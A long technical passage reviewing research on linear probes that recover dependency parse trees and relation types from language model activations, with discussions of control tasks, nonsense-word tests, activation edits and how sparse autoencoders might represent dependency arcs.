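Two subject arcs with a cosine of 0.8 add (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the loss, and two that point in opposite directions add 4. A subject arc and an object arc add the square of their cosine, which is 0.09 for a cosine of either 0.3 or −0.3, so the loss is lowest when arcs of different types are perpendicular. The comparison assumes that every vector runs the same way between dependent and head. Diego-Simón and colleagues made this explicit with a sign factor in their 2025 study. They also found that the probe, like the structural probe,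 is less accurate on distant and deeply embedded words.

After training, the researchers sum the arc vectors of each type c to get a prototype, V_c. This gives a relation direction, which is a fixed direction in the tree subspace shared by all arcs of that type. To label an arc between words i and j, they compute B(h_i − h_j) and choose the type whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine with it. The head is i if that cosine is positive and j if it is negative.

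In an ideal case, let the subject direction be (1, 0) and the object direction (0, 1), and place the verb at zero.

| | "The cat chases the mouse" | "The mouse chases the cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Position of "chases" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Position of "cat" | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Position of "mouse" | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Squared distance, "chases" to "cat" | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance, "chases" to "mouse" | 1 | 1 |
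| Squared distance, "cat" to "mouse" | 2 | 2 |

The distances are identical, but "chases" minus "cat" is (1, 0) on the left, where the cat is the subject, and (0, 1) on the right, where it is the object. Subtracting in the opposite order gives (−1, 0) on the left. This still matches the subject direction except for its sign, which is negative because the word being subtracted, "chases", is the head.

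For these three words, the two terms of the loss agree, though they conflict whenever a sentence contains two arcs of the same type.

### Labelled and unlabelled scores

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with the English Web Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of blogs, emails, reviews and other web text. After removing sentences with email or web addresses, they had 11,827 sentences for training and 1,869 for testing. The probe performed best at layer 16 in all three models.

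To test direction alone, the researchers computed the cosine between pairs of true arcs from the test set. The score in the table is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that two arcs of the same type have a higher cosine than two arcs of different types. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Arc vectors | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95 |
| Raw activations, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
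| Polar Probe on a model with random weights | 50 |

The last row shows that the probe cannot create relation directions from an arbitrary network, even when its training rewards them. The structural probe separates types less well than raw activations do, which is harder to reconcile with the clusters in multilingual BERT. One reason may be that the cosine test rewards a single direction per label, while several of the clusters split a label into parts. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that raw activations do well because words of the same class, such as nouns or verbs, lie close together, so an arc from a verb to a noun already differs from an arc from a noun to an article. Either way, fitting tree distances does not by itself line up all the arcs of a type.

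The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share of arcs for which the probe finds the right words, head and label. At layer 16 it was 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, the Polar Probe's LAS was about 90% higher than the structural probe's, but their UUAS was the same, so the angular term added relation types without changing the accuracy of the tree itself.

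Performance on Llama-2-7B peaked when the subspace had 128 dimensions, more than the 37 needed to give each of the 37 Universal Dependencies relations a direction perpendicular to all the others.

The directions were also stable when sentences became more complex. Diego-Simón and colleagues built 100 sentences in three versions, starting from simple ones such as "The book fascinates my teacher", then inserting a relative clause, then a further phrase inside that clause. The main clause's words had almost the same arrangement in the probe's subspace in all three versions. Natural text is more varied than these constructed sentences, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that the distance probe recovers a relation's arcs less often when the relation's heads are more varied, in all five models they tested.

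### Reading the label from one word

An arc's type does not have to be a property of two words. Every word except the root has exactly one incoming arc, so each word can carry the label of that arc. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, used this fact to build DepProbe, which applies a linear classifier to one activation at a time:

p(label | word i) = softmax(L h_i)

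The matrix L produces one score per relation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On English text, this classifier predicted the right relation for 86% of words at layer 7 of multilingual BERT. DepProbe combines the classifier with a distance probe on layer 6. It starts from the word most likely to be the root and repeatedly attaches the nearest remaining word to the tree, so every arc points away from the root.

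DepProbe's LAS averaged 60 across 13 languages, with a high of 73. A full parser that also adjusts the language model's weights averaged 88, but it trains 183 million parameters, compared with DepProbe's 127,000. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the Polar Probe matches DepProbe's performance.

A high AUC for relation type does not by itself show that the model encodes which words an arc connects. Suppose a linear map kept only a code for "this word is a subject" and sent every verb to zero. The difference between any verb and any subject would then point in the same direction, even if the subject belonged to a different verb. The AUC test would not detect this because it uses only true arcs. The distance term and LAS do test whether the probe joins the right words.

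### Relations described in text

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same code represents relations that a text describes, as in "The ball is left of the plane". They built five kinds of small graph: variables ordered by size, objects on a grid, people who follow or help one another, family trees, and metro maps. They wrote several descriptions of each graph, listing its relations in random order. Related entities tend to appear near each other in such text, so they ended each prompt with a list of the entities in a fixed order and probed the activations on that list.

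The new version keeps both terms but changes how each works. The distance term rewards ranking distances correctly rather than matching their exact values. The angular term uses one learned prototype per relation and pushes the cosine between an arc and its prototype towards 1, or towards −1 if the relation runs the other way.

On 50 unseen graphs per domain, Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters gave rank correlations of about 0.80 for which entities are related and 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation. These scores peaked around layers 12 to 15, while a model with random weights scored close to zero. Scores also rose during the training of OLMo-7B and with model size in the Pythia family. About 32 dimensions captured most of the performance.

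The code was fragile in some respects. Scores fell as graphs grew, and adding only two entities cut the type score by more than half for metro maps and for people following or helping one another. Rewording the relations reduced scores modestly and changing the entity names reduced them much more, though the probe stayed well above chance.

The code cannot represent some graphs exactly. If "mother of" and "father of" are fixed directions, a person's mother's father and father's mother are assigned the same point, because vector addition ignores order. The probe can still be accurate for close relatives.

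Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They asked questions such as which variable is immediately greater than y, took the learned direction p for a relation, and mapped it back into activation space with the pseudoinverse of B, written B⁺:

h → h + αsB⁺p

They applied this change to the activation of the correct answer's token, with strength α and sign s. In the middle layers, a positive sign raised the probability of the correct answer and a negative sign lowered it. Both changes are the same size, so disturbing the activation cannot by itself explain the contrast. But the comparison does not show whether another relation's direction would have helped just as much. If it would have, the vector made the entity more prominent without conveying the relation. In a separate test, the correct answer tended to score lower when the probe made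 larger errors in relation type, but not when it made larger errors in distance.

### What a sparse dictionary could learn

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder has a fixed decoder direction, which it uses for every token on which it is active. A relation direction is also fixed across sentences, and the pseudoinverse turns it into a vector in activation space, so it has the right form for a dictionary entry. But the probe finds it in the difference between two activations, while the autoencoder receives one activation at a time. In the ideal example above, "cat" lies at (−1, 0) only because the verb is at zero. If the verb were the head of an embedded clause, both words would lie elsewhere, and the subject direction would appear on its own only in the difference between their positions.

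*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* proposes training a dictionary on such differences to find "relation features", and warns that ordinary dictionary learning may miss relational information, which it calls "dark matter". It does not test the proposal. Anyone who tried it would have to choose which pairs of words to subtract, and without a parse to guide the choice, most pairs would have no arc between them.

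Those other pairs may still be useful. If relation directions were exact, the difference between any two words would be a signed sum of the directions along the path between them, as in the construction of Coenen and colleagues. In the first example, "cat" minus "mouse" is (−1, 1), the object direction minus the subject direction. A pair m arcs apart would need at most m relation directions, so nearby pairs would have sparse codes. A standard autoencoder allows only positive activations, so it would need two latents per relation, one for each sign.

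A dictionary trained on single activations could more easily learn what DepProbe reads, for example with a latent that is active on every subject. In "The dog barked and the cat ran", that latent would be active on both nouns but would not show which noun goes with which verb.

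## Whether the tree geometry reflects syntax that the model uses

Researchers trained the probes in the last two sections on annotated sentences and tested them on other, similar sentences. A probe could score well when the language model does not represent syntax, because the probe might learn the annotation from its training data or rely on word meanings or word order. Even if the activations do contain the tree, the model might not use it.

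### Control tasks

A probe with enough trainable weights could learn to parse largely from word identities, using the language model's representations as little more than a code for each word. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a control task. When the real task is to find each word's head, the control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary a rule to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. If "dog" is assigned the last-word rule, its correct answer is always the final word of the sentence. Because the rules are random, a probe can follow them only by memorising each word's rule. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

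Hewitt and Liang probed the first contextual layer of ELMo on the Penn Treebank. Their bilinear probe scores each candidate head j for word i as h_jᵀAh_i, where A is a trained matrix. Of the probes they tested, this one is the most similar to the structural probe, and the others are small neural networks. Dropout sets a random 40% of a probe's inputs to zero during training.

| Probe | Heads found (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
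|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The neural network probes found more heads, but they also learned the random rules about as well as grammar, so their extra accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The bilinear probe also memorised a good deal. Hewitt and Liang concluded that all the usual probes had far more capacity than they needed.

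They also probed an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. The bilinear probe found 79.9% of heads on this layer, against 89.7% on the trained one. Its control accuracy, calculated from the selectivity figures, was 84.2% on the untrained layer and 83.0% on the trained one. Memorising was no easier on the trained layer, so it cannot explain the ten-point gain in real accuracy.

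*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes the design of control tasks, which give each word a single answer, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. The best model for a control task therefore just memorises the answers, and the task is not much like language. On this view, low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise a list, but not whether it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and reports that this measure does not need the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

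None of these tests covers the structural probe directly. Hewitt and Liang's random attachments do not form trees, so they define no distances for the probe to fit. The closest test is by Limisiewicz and Mareček, whose linear probe fitted randomly generated trees poorly even on its training sentences. The results of Vigneaux and colleagues on a model pretrained on shuffled sentences are further evidence, because a probe that could learn to parse by itself should have recovered far more arcs from that model. There is therefore little reason to suspect that the structural probe does the parsing itself, though this remains a serious concern for larger probes.

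### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe might also link "ate" to "sandwich" because sandwiches are things people eat. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this cue from the test sentences. In the test part of the English Web Treebank, they replaced regular nouns, adjectives, adverbs and verbs (except past forms) with invented words that look English and have the right endings. "The dog chases a cat" might become "The prall snerks a vone". The grammar and the parse tree stay the same. They named the result after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

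They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using activations from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both versions of the corpus. The parser-style probe, whose loss rewards correct trees, fell by 15.4 points of UUAS on average but still beat every baseline. On BERT, it led context-free word vectors with position information by 20.4 points.

The structural probe did worse. It is scored here by distance correlation and compared with a "majority tree" baseline, built from the arcs that occur most often in sentences of the same length. This baseline ignores the words, so the substitution does not affect it.

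| Model | Lead over majority tree, ordinary text | Lead, nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 of the chain of neighbouring words.

The leads were small even on ordinary text, because short sentences have few possible trees. Five words can form only 125 undirected, unlabelled trees, and some of these are much more common than others. Adding directions and labels raises the number to more than a billion, so a test on labelled trees would be harder to pass by guessing. The Polar Probe, which predicts labels, came three years later.

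Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. They trained the probes only on ordinary sentences because they had too few invented words to build a training set. A probe that learned to rely on meaning would do worse on invented words even if the activations also encoded syntax separately from meaning. Part of the drop may also come from uncertainty about word classes, because the model has to infer the class of "vone" from its ending and the neighbouring words, whereas "cat" is a familiar noun.

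A later result supports this reading. In their 2025 study of structural and Polar Probes, Diego-Simón and colleagues sorted arcs by the surprisal of their two words, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the language model gave them. Surprisal had little effect on whether the probe recovered the arc. If the probe depended on familiar combinations of words, it should have failed more often on unlikely ones. But unlikely words still have meanings and word classes, so the result on nonsense words still stands.

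### Distance and depth

That chain scores well without any model, so word order is the most obvious shortcut for a probe. To measure how much word order matters, Diego-Simón and colleagues, in the same 2025 study, trained both probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and scored each true arc separately. On web text, accuracy fell with the distance between the two words and with the depth of the head in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the trained probes did about as well as distances between raw activations.

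Long arcs differ from short ones in ways besides length, so the researchers also generated 80,000 sentences from templates to vary one property at a time. They lengthened the subject arc by inserting adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy on that arc by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because its training on relation types makes it less dependent on position.

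The tests varied depth by nesting clauses inside one another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb are always adjacent, yet the probes recovered the arc between them less often as the nesting got deeper. But within one such sentence, the inner pairs scored higher than the outer ones, despite being deeper, because their words are closer together.

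Even with a single noun between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". A spanning tree has a fixed number of arcs, so the false arc replaces a true one, usually the arc between the preposition and its noun. The probe did somewhat better on these sentences with activations from BERT, which uses context on both sides of each word, than with activations from the left-to-right models.

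The errors were more common when the two nouns agreed in number. Earlier studies found the opposite effect on the models' own predictions, where a second noun with the same number makes a model more confident of the correct verb form. The two findings are compatible because if both nouns are plural, for example, a tree with the wrong subject would still lead to the right verb form.

Vigneaux and colleagues asked whether distance matters equally for every grammatical relation. They computed the share of arcs recovered separately for each of 42 relations and fitted a regression to these shares. One predictor was the average logarithm of the distance between the two words, and another was the spread of that logarithm. The third measured how varied a relation's heads are:

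H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's arcs whose head is the word x, and Z(x, y) is the cosine between the word vectors of x and y, with negative values set to zero. H is entropy corrected for similarity between heads. Suppose a relation has two equally common heads. If their vectors are perpendicular, H is 1 bit. If their cosine is 0.8, H is −log₂(0.5 + 0.4), or 0.15 bits, because the two heads nearly count as one.

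For BERT-base, the three predictors explained 74% of the variance between relations. Each extra bit of head entropy lowered the predicted share of recovered arcs by 8 points. The coefficient for log distance was −0.252, so if the logarithms are natural, as in the researchers' formula for decay with distance, doubling the typical distance lowers the predicted share by about 17 points. A wider spread of distances raised it slightly. The coefficients had the same signs in all five models the researchers tested, and the predictors explained 61% to 75% of the variance.

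The model trained on shuffled sentences is a check that these effects do not come from the treebank or the scoring. With the same predictors and trees, the coefficient for distance shrank to −0.002 and the explained variance fell to 20%. Multiword expressions such as "as well as", which the probe recovers best in BERT, were among the worst recovered in the shuffled model. The researchers infer that BERT may learn these phrases much as it learns any frequent string.

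These findings are evidence against a fully abstract code. An ideal embedding would treat every arc alike, but the probe does worse when heads vary and when words are far apart. Still, the probe must use more than adjacency. Clausal complements, such as "needs" in "I think he needs cookies", span the widest range of distances in the treebank, and BERT-base's probe recovered them about equally well at all of them. On web text, both probes beat a baseline built from word positions by a wide margin.

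It is unclear how much of the weakness is due to the probe. Most arcs in the training data join neighbouring words, so training does little to make the probe fit the rest well. Diego-Simón and colleagues also suggest that the models may encode syntax on a curved surface that a linear map distorts, or may not represent long dependencies faithfully. They recommend training a probe on sentences with many long arcs, which would help to separate these explanations.

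### Probe scores and grammatical judgements

If models relied on the trees that the probe recovers, we might expect models with better trees to have better grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and T5. It measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ slightly, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 13 phenomena.

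For each model, the researchers trained the structural probe, its orthogonal variant, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They then used a regression across the models to predict BLiMP accuracy from the probe's score on the grammatical sentences.

A better model may have richer activations, which would raise both numbers. A control probe unrelated to trees checks for this. It predicts how far apart two words of the same class lie in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that don't change with context.

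| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head prediction | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control (word vectors) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means that ten more points of UUAS are associated with 1.3 more points on BLiMP, but the relationship is too weak to distinguish from chance. The control probe predicts grammar about as well as the structural probe does.

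Among the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement, the matching of "himself" or "herself" to the right noun, gave a significant result. The structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy on it with adjusted R² of 0.27 and 0.36. But the control probe, which by design carries no information about trees or verb forms, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms with an adjusted R² of 0.30. A single correlation of this size is therefore weak evidence that syntax is responsible. Subject-verb agreement, which depends directly on one arc of the tree, showed no relationship.

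Agarwal and colleagues then looked at that arc. In the example above, the model needs to know that "prints", not "vase", is the subject of "aggravate". For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they compared whether the probe recovered the crucial arc with whether the model preferred the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results disagreed in 40 to 60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated yes-or-no results would disagree half the time if either were right half the time.

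This is good evidence against using a probe's score to rank models by how well they handle grammar, but weaker evidence that models don't use the tree. With 32 models, a modest relationship could easily miss significance, and a comparison between models does not show how any one of them reaches its answer. A model could make good use of a rough tree, or it could encode the right arc in a form that a linear probe misses. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models' internals, and they present their result as a limit on what probing reveals.

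### Editing the tree

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) did intervene, in *What if This Modified That?* They used sentences with two valid parses and a missing word that depends on the parse. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if she saw both of them, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

The researchers ran BERT-large up to some layer, where a trained probe can predict a tree from the activations. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction matched one of the two parses. They then passed the edited activations through the remaining layers and compared the probabilities of singular and plural fillers. Other researchers had erased syntactic information and found that performance fell. This edit instead replaces one valid reading with another, so a model that uses the tree should change its answer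 in a predictable direction.

When the edit came from a distance probe, the word-filling model's probabilities moved towards words that fit the chosen parse, both in the 243 sentences of the type above and in 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect. Distance probes with hidden layers sometimes had an advantage over the linear one.

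Probes recovered parse trees with high accuracy from a second version of BERT, fine-tuned to answer questions, but editing those trees did not change the model's answers to match. This is the clearest case in which a model's activations contain a tree that its output does not follow. One test asked who was desperate in the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", where the answer depends on whether the relative clause describes both groups or only the men.

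Some of the positive result might also come from changes in directions that the probe doesn't read. Plain gradient descent on a linear probe's loss changes an activation only along the directions the probe reads. But Tucker and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately, so their edits could shift the activation in other directions too. Those shifts would still have to match the chosen parse to contribute to the effect.

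Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues also changed Llama 3's answers by editing relation directions, but their prompts described family trees and metro maps rather than testing the grammar of ordinary sentences. Tucker and colleagues' result on ordinary sentences has a counterpart in GPT-2, a left-to-right model. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Eisape and colleagues used syntactic probes to guide edits to GPT-2's internal states while it generated text. The edits steered the model's predictions on ambiguous sentence openings.

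### Which syntax the geometry follows

A probe learns whatever trees it is trained on, and probes have scored well on both Stanford Dependencies and Universal Dependencies, although the two schemes treat prepositions differently. A good score therefore shows that activations contain something close to the annotated tree, but not that this annotation describes them best.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) looks for distinctions that the annotation leaves out. It draws on the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's later theory of grammar, in which a sentence is built in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, most of its interior is closed to further operations. The paper compares three kinds of embedded clause.

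| Embedded clause | Example | Added phases | Change in subject-verb distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 0 | baseline |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 2 | −0.10 to −0.29 |

They intended the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb to be one arc apart in all three, so a probe that had learned only tree distance should give the same distance each time. The last column gives the measured changes in this distance, as medians over layers for each of 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The baseline distance was between 2 and 3, so the changes are small, but they had the same signs in every model. Chen and Chin suggest that the changes arise because words inside one completed phase lie closer together. The subject and verb share such a phase in the finite clause, whereas the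 edge of a smaller phase separates them in the infinitival clause.

Simpler explanations account for part of this. The word "to" separates subject and verb in the infinitival clause, and arcs are known to be longer between words that are farther apart in the string. Chen and Chin acknowledge this and base their argument on the finite clause, where the distance shrinks even though subject and verb are adjacent, as they are in the bare clause. Their control for the meaning of the main verb gives this argument less support. It uses "expect" for both kinds of clause, as in "What did she expect he ate?". The infinitival distance was still larger than the finite one in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. But the finite distance was no longer reliably below the baseline, and in four models it was slightly above. The word "to" alone could produce the remaining difference between the two clauses.

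The annotation may also favour the finite clause. Some analyses treat "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", which puts it two arcs from "eat", whereas "he" in "think he ate" is always one arc from its verb. Chen and Chin mention this analysis, and reply that the distance only needs to be constant. They ran an automatic parser on their test sentences and found a constant subject-verb distance in 98.8% of items. But the probe learned its distances from the English Web Treebank. If that treebank's annotators attached "him" to the main verb and "he" to the embedded one, the probe's training alone would shorten the finite distance.

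The strongest part of the study is an intervention that replaced the activation at the main verb with the one from a matching sentence of the other type, so that "expect" carried the activation of "think", while the words stayed the same. The study then measured probe distances at later layers. Phase theory predicts that swapping in a finite-type verb brings the embedded subject and verb closer together and moves the subject away from "what", and that the opposite swap does the reverse. All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models, and most were 0.2 to 0.6 in size. Exchanging two verbs of the same type changed the distances by at most 0.08 in 11 of the models.

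The words stay fixed, so neither "to" nor the length of the clause can explain these changes. The positions of later words in the tree subspace therefore depend on what the model has computed at the main verb. Chen and Chin call phases one possible account, but a model would also move the two words in this way if it treated the pronoun as the subject of the lower verb after "think" and as the object of the main verb after "expect". Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' predictions depend on any of this.

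### How strong a claim the evidence allows

The geometry is well established in models much newer than BERT. Chen and Chin probed 13 base models and, at each model's best layer, recovered 56 to 67% of the arcs in held-out web text, with distance correlations of 0.65 to 0.76. They did not test instruction-tuned or larger models.

The evidence supports the claim that these models encode an approximate dependency tree that a linear map can recover. The approximation is best for nearby words and for relations with similar heads, and some of what the probe detects is word order or word class that correlates with syntax. The evidence that models use this tree to predict the next word is much weaker. Experiments on GPT-2 and one version of BERT support this claim directly, but results from another version of BERT contradict it, and all of these models are old. The most informative next experiment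 would be to repeat Tucker and colleagues' edits on a current left-to-right model, confining the changes to the tree subspace and comparing them with a same-sized edit in random directions.

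## Why a dependency arc is not a feature of one word

Rewriting the structural probe's distance in terms of latents shows which parts of a tree the code for a single word can hold.

### Tree distance in terms of latents

For word i, the autoencoder's reconstruction is

h_i ≈ c + Σ_p z_ip d_p

where z_ip is the strength of latent p and d_p is its decoder direction. Subtracting the activation of word j removes the constant c and leaves the differences in strength, Δ_p = z_ip − z_jp. The probe's squared distance is then

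‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ Σ_p Σ_q Δ_p Δ_q G_pq, where G_pq = (Bd_p) · (Bd_q)

The weights G_pq depend only on the probe and the dictionary, so they are the same for every sentence. A latent drops out of the sum if B maps its direction to zero or if the latent is equally active on both words. With 20 latents active per token, up to 40 of the differences are nonzero, so a single distance can have 40 squared terms and 780 cross terms.

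The same distance can also be written as

‖Bh_i‖² + ‖Bh_j‖² − 2(Bh_i) · (Bh_j)

The exact embedding of Coenen and colleagues represents each word as the sum of the arc vectors on its path from the root. The squared length of a word's vector is its depth, and the dot product of two words' vectors is the number of arcs their paths share. The distance between two words in the tree is therefore the sum of their depths minus twice the number of shared arcs. In "The dog chased a cat", "The" and "dog" have depths 2 and 1 and share the subject arc, so their distance is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. "The" and "cat" also have depths 2 and 1 but share no arc, so their distance is 3. The distance depends on each word's depth and on the number of shared arcs, which is defined only for a pair of words.

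### One vector per arc or one direction per relation

An autoencoder benefits from giving a latent to a direction only if that direction occurs on many tokens. The exact embedding has one vector per arc, so a dictionary could learn these vectors only if they recur in other sentences. The toy derivation below, which is not from a published paper, compares two extreme cases. Either every arc has its own vector, or all arcs of the same type share a relation direction, as the Polar Probe's training encourages. All the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

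| Word | One vector per arc | One direction per relation |
|---|---|---|
| chased | 0 | 0 |
| dog | e₁ | subject |
| The | e₁ + e₂ | subject + determiner |
| cat | e₃ | object |
| a | e₃ + e₄ | object + determiner |

With one vector per arc, all ten distances are correct, but e₁ can point in a different direction in the next sentence. If a model used new vectors for each sentence, a million sentences of 20 words would contain 19 million arc vectors. No direction would recur often enough for a dictionary to learn a latent for it, even though the activations would encode every tree exactly.

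If each relation has one direction, a dictionary could easily learn "determiner", which occurs in almost every English sentence. The "subject" latent would be active on "The" as well as on "dog", because the path from the root to "The" passes through the subject arc. It would therefore mean "inside the subject phrase", whereas DepProbe labels each word with the type of its own incoming arc. Checking whether a subject latent is active on the article would distinguish the two codes.

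Sharing directions also changes one of the ten distances between words. "The" minus "a" is now subject + determiner − object − determiner. The determiner directions cancel, leaving subject − object, so the squared distance is 2 instead of 4. All four arcs still have length 1 and every other pair is at least 2 apart, so the minimum spanning tree is correct and UUAS is 100%. But the distance correlation, averaged over the five words, falls from 1 to 0.85.

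In general, the squared distance under shared directions is

Σ_r (n_r(i) − n_r(j))²

where n_r(i) is the number of arcs of type r on the path from the root to word i. Equal counts cancel even when they come from different arcs, which brings words too close together. Repeated relations on one path have the opposite effect. In "a friend of a colleague of Anna", two arcs of the same type lead from "friend" to "colleague" and from "colleague" to "Anna". "Anna" therefore lies at twice the relation direction from "friend", a squared distance of 4 where the tree distance is 2.

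The recovered tree is wrong when a word has two dependents of the same type. In "the big red dog", both adjectives have the same position, that of "dog" plus the adjective direction, so the distance between them is 0 instead of 2. Kruskal's algorithm links "big" to "red" first and then attaches only one of them to "dog", and so misses one of the phrase's three arcs.

The error also affects the words below the two dependents. In "She left on Monday with Anna", Universal Dependencies attaches "Monday" and "Anna" to the verb with the same relation, and each preposition to its noun. "Monday" and "Anna" are at the same point, and "on" and "with" are together at another, so the spanning tree joins the words in each pair and recovers at most three of the five arcs.

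A model could compromise by building each arc vector from a shared part and a part unique to that arc. If two arcs of length 1 share a head and have cosine s between them, their dependents are at a squared distance of 2 − 2s. The minimum spanning tree is sure to recover both arcs only if this distance is greater than 1, so s must be below 0.5. The distance term of the Polar Probe's loss pulls s towards 0, while the angular term pulls it towards 1. At s = 0.8, "big" and "red" would be at a squared distance of 0.4, and the tree would still link them to each other.

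Such a compromise might explain why the Polar Probe did best with more dimensions than the relation directions alone need. A dictionary could learn the shared part of each arc vector, but the part that separates "big" from "red" would be as hard to learn as if each arc had its own vector.

The label is the easier part of a dependency arc to capture in a dictionary. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) trained a dictionary both to reconstruct the token vectors of a small sentence-embedding model and to predict linguistic labels such as part of speech and dependency relation. Its best version had only 64 entries, some of which specialised in particular syntactic categories. Because the labels were used in training, the result shows that a small dictionary can represent them, but not that an autoencoder trained without them would find them.

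### Other ways to store an arc

The tree geometry is one of several ways to encode relations between words. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, a 2024 survey by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, describes others and considers how dictionary learning would decompose them. Their analysis is theoretical and uses idealised vectors. The examples below apply it to the subject arc between "dog" and "chased".

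**Matrix binding.** The model could add a transformed copy of one word's vector to the other's. If x holds the features of "chased" and y those of "dog", the activation at "chased" becomes

z = x + Ay

where A is a fixed matrix for the subject relation. Adding y without the matrix would lose the distinction between a word's own features and those of its subject. Wattenberg and Viégas consider the case where x and y are independent sparse sums of the same m feature directions and A is a random orthogonal matrix. The directions Av are then almost perpendicular to the original directions v, so z is a sparse sum of 2m directions, and a good dictionary would find all of them. They call the second set echo features. The dictionary would have one latent for "animal" and another, on verbs, for "has an animal as its subject".

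If each of the 37 relations of Universal Dependencies has its own matrix, one feature could have up to 38 latents. A dictionary of 16,384 latents could then hold complete sets for only about 430 features. The number of copies grows further if the matrices are applied repeatedly, so that each node of a binary tree contains transformed copies of its two children. A feature that can occur anywhere in the top four levels of such a tree could have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 latents.

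Attention does something similar, since each head multiplies vectors from other tokens by a fixed matrix and adds the result. But these matrices have low rank and aren't guaranteed to keep the copies nearly perpendicular. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real models produce echo features on a large scale. They suggest testing this by looking for a single matrix that maps many latents onto other latents.

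Even a full set of features describing the words a given word is linked to would not always identify an arc. In "The dog that chased a cat bit another dog", a latent for "has an animal as its subject" would be active on "bit", but it would not show which of the three animals is its subject.

**Pointers.** The model could instead add the position of the related word:

z = x + Ap₂

Here p₂ is the vector for the second position in the text, where "dog" is. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study by Prakash and colleagues that found a circuit of this kind, which uses positions to link an entity to information about it elsewhere in the text. Positions recur across texts, so a dictionary could learn a latent for "the subject is at position 2". Unlike an echo feature, this latent would identify the word exactly. But the dictionary would again need many latents, since 37 relations and 50 positions make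 1,850 combinations.

A model could also mark two words as related by giving them the same tag. In the scheme Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023, a low-rank matrix extracts the tag from each activation, and two tokens belong together if their tags are close. The tags could be effectively random in every new text, as long as different tags are far apart. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that dictionary learning may then find no useful signal, which is the same difficulty as when every arc gets a new vector.

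One possible link to the parse tree is a tag that an adjective shares with its noun, which might remain after applying the structural probe and removing the component along the adjective direction. In the toy version with shared directions, removing the adjective direction from "The big dog chased a red cat" puts "big" at the same point as "dog" and "red" at the same point as "cat". The tags here would be "subject" and "object", which recur across sentences.

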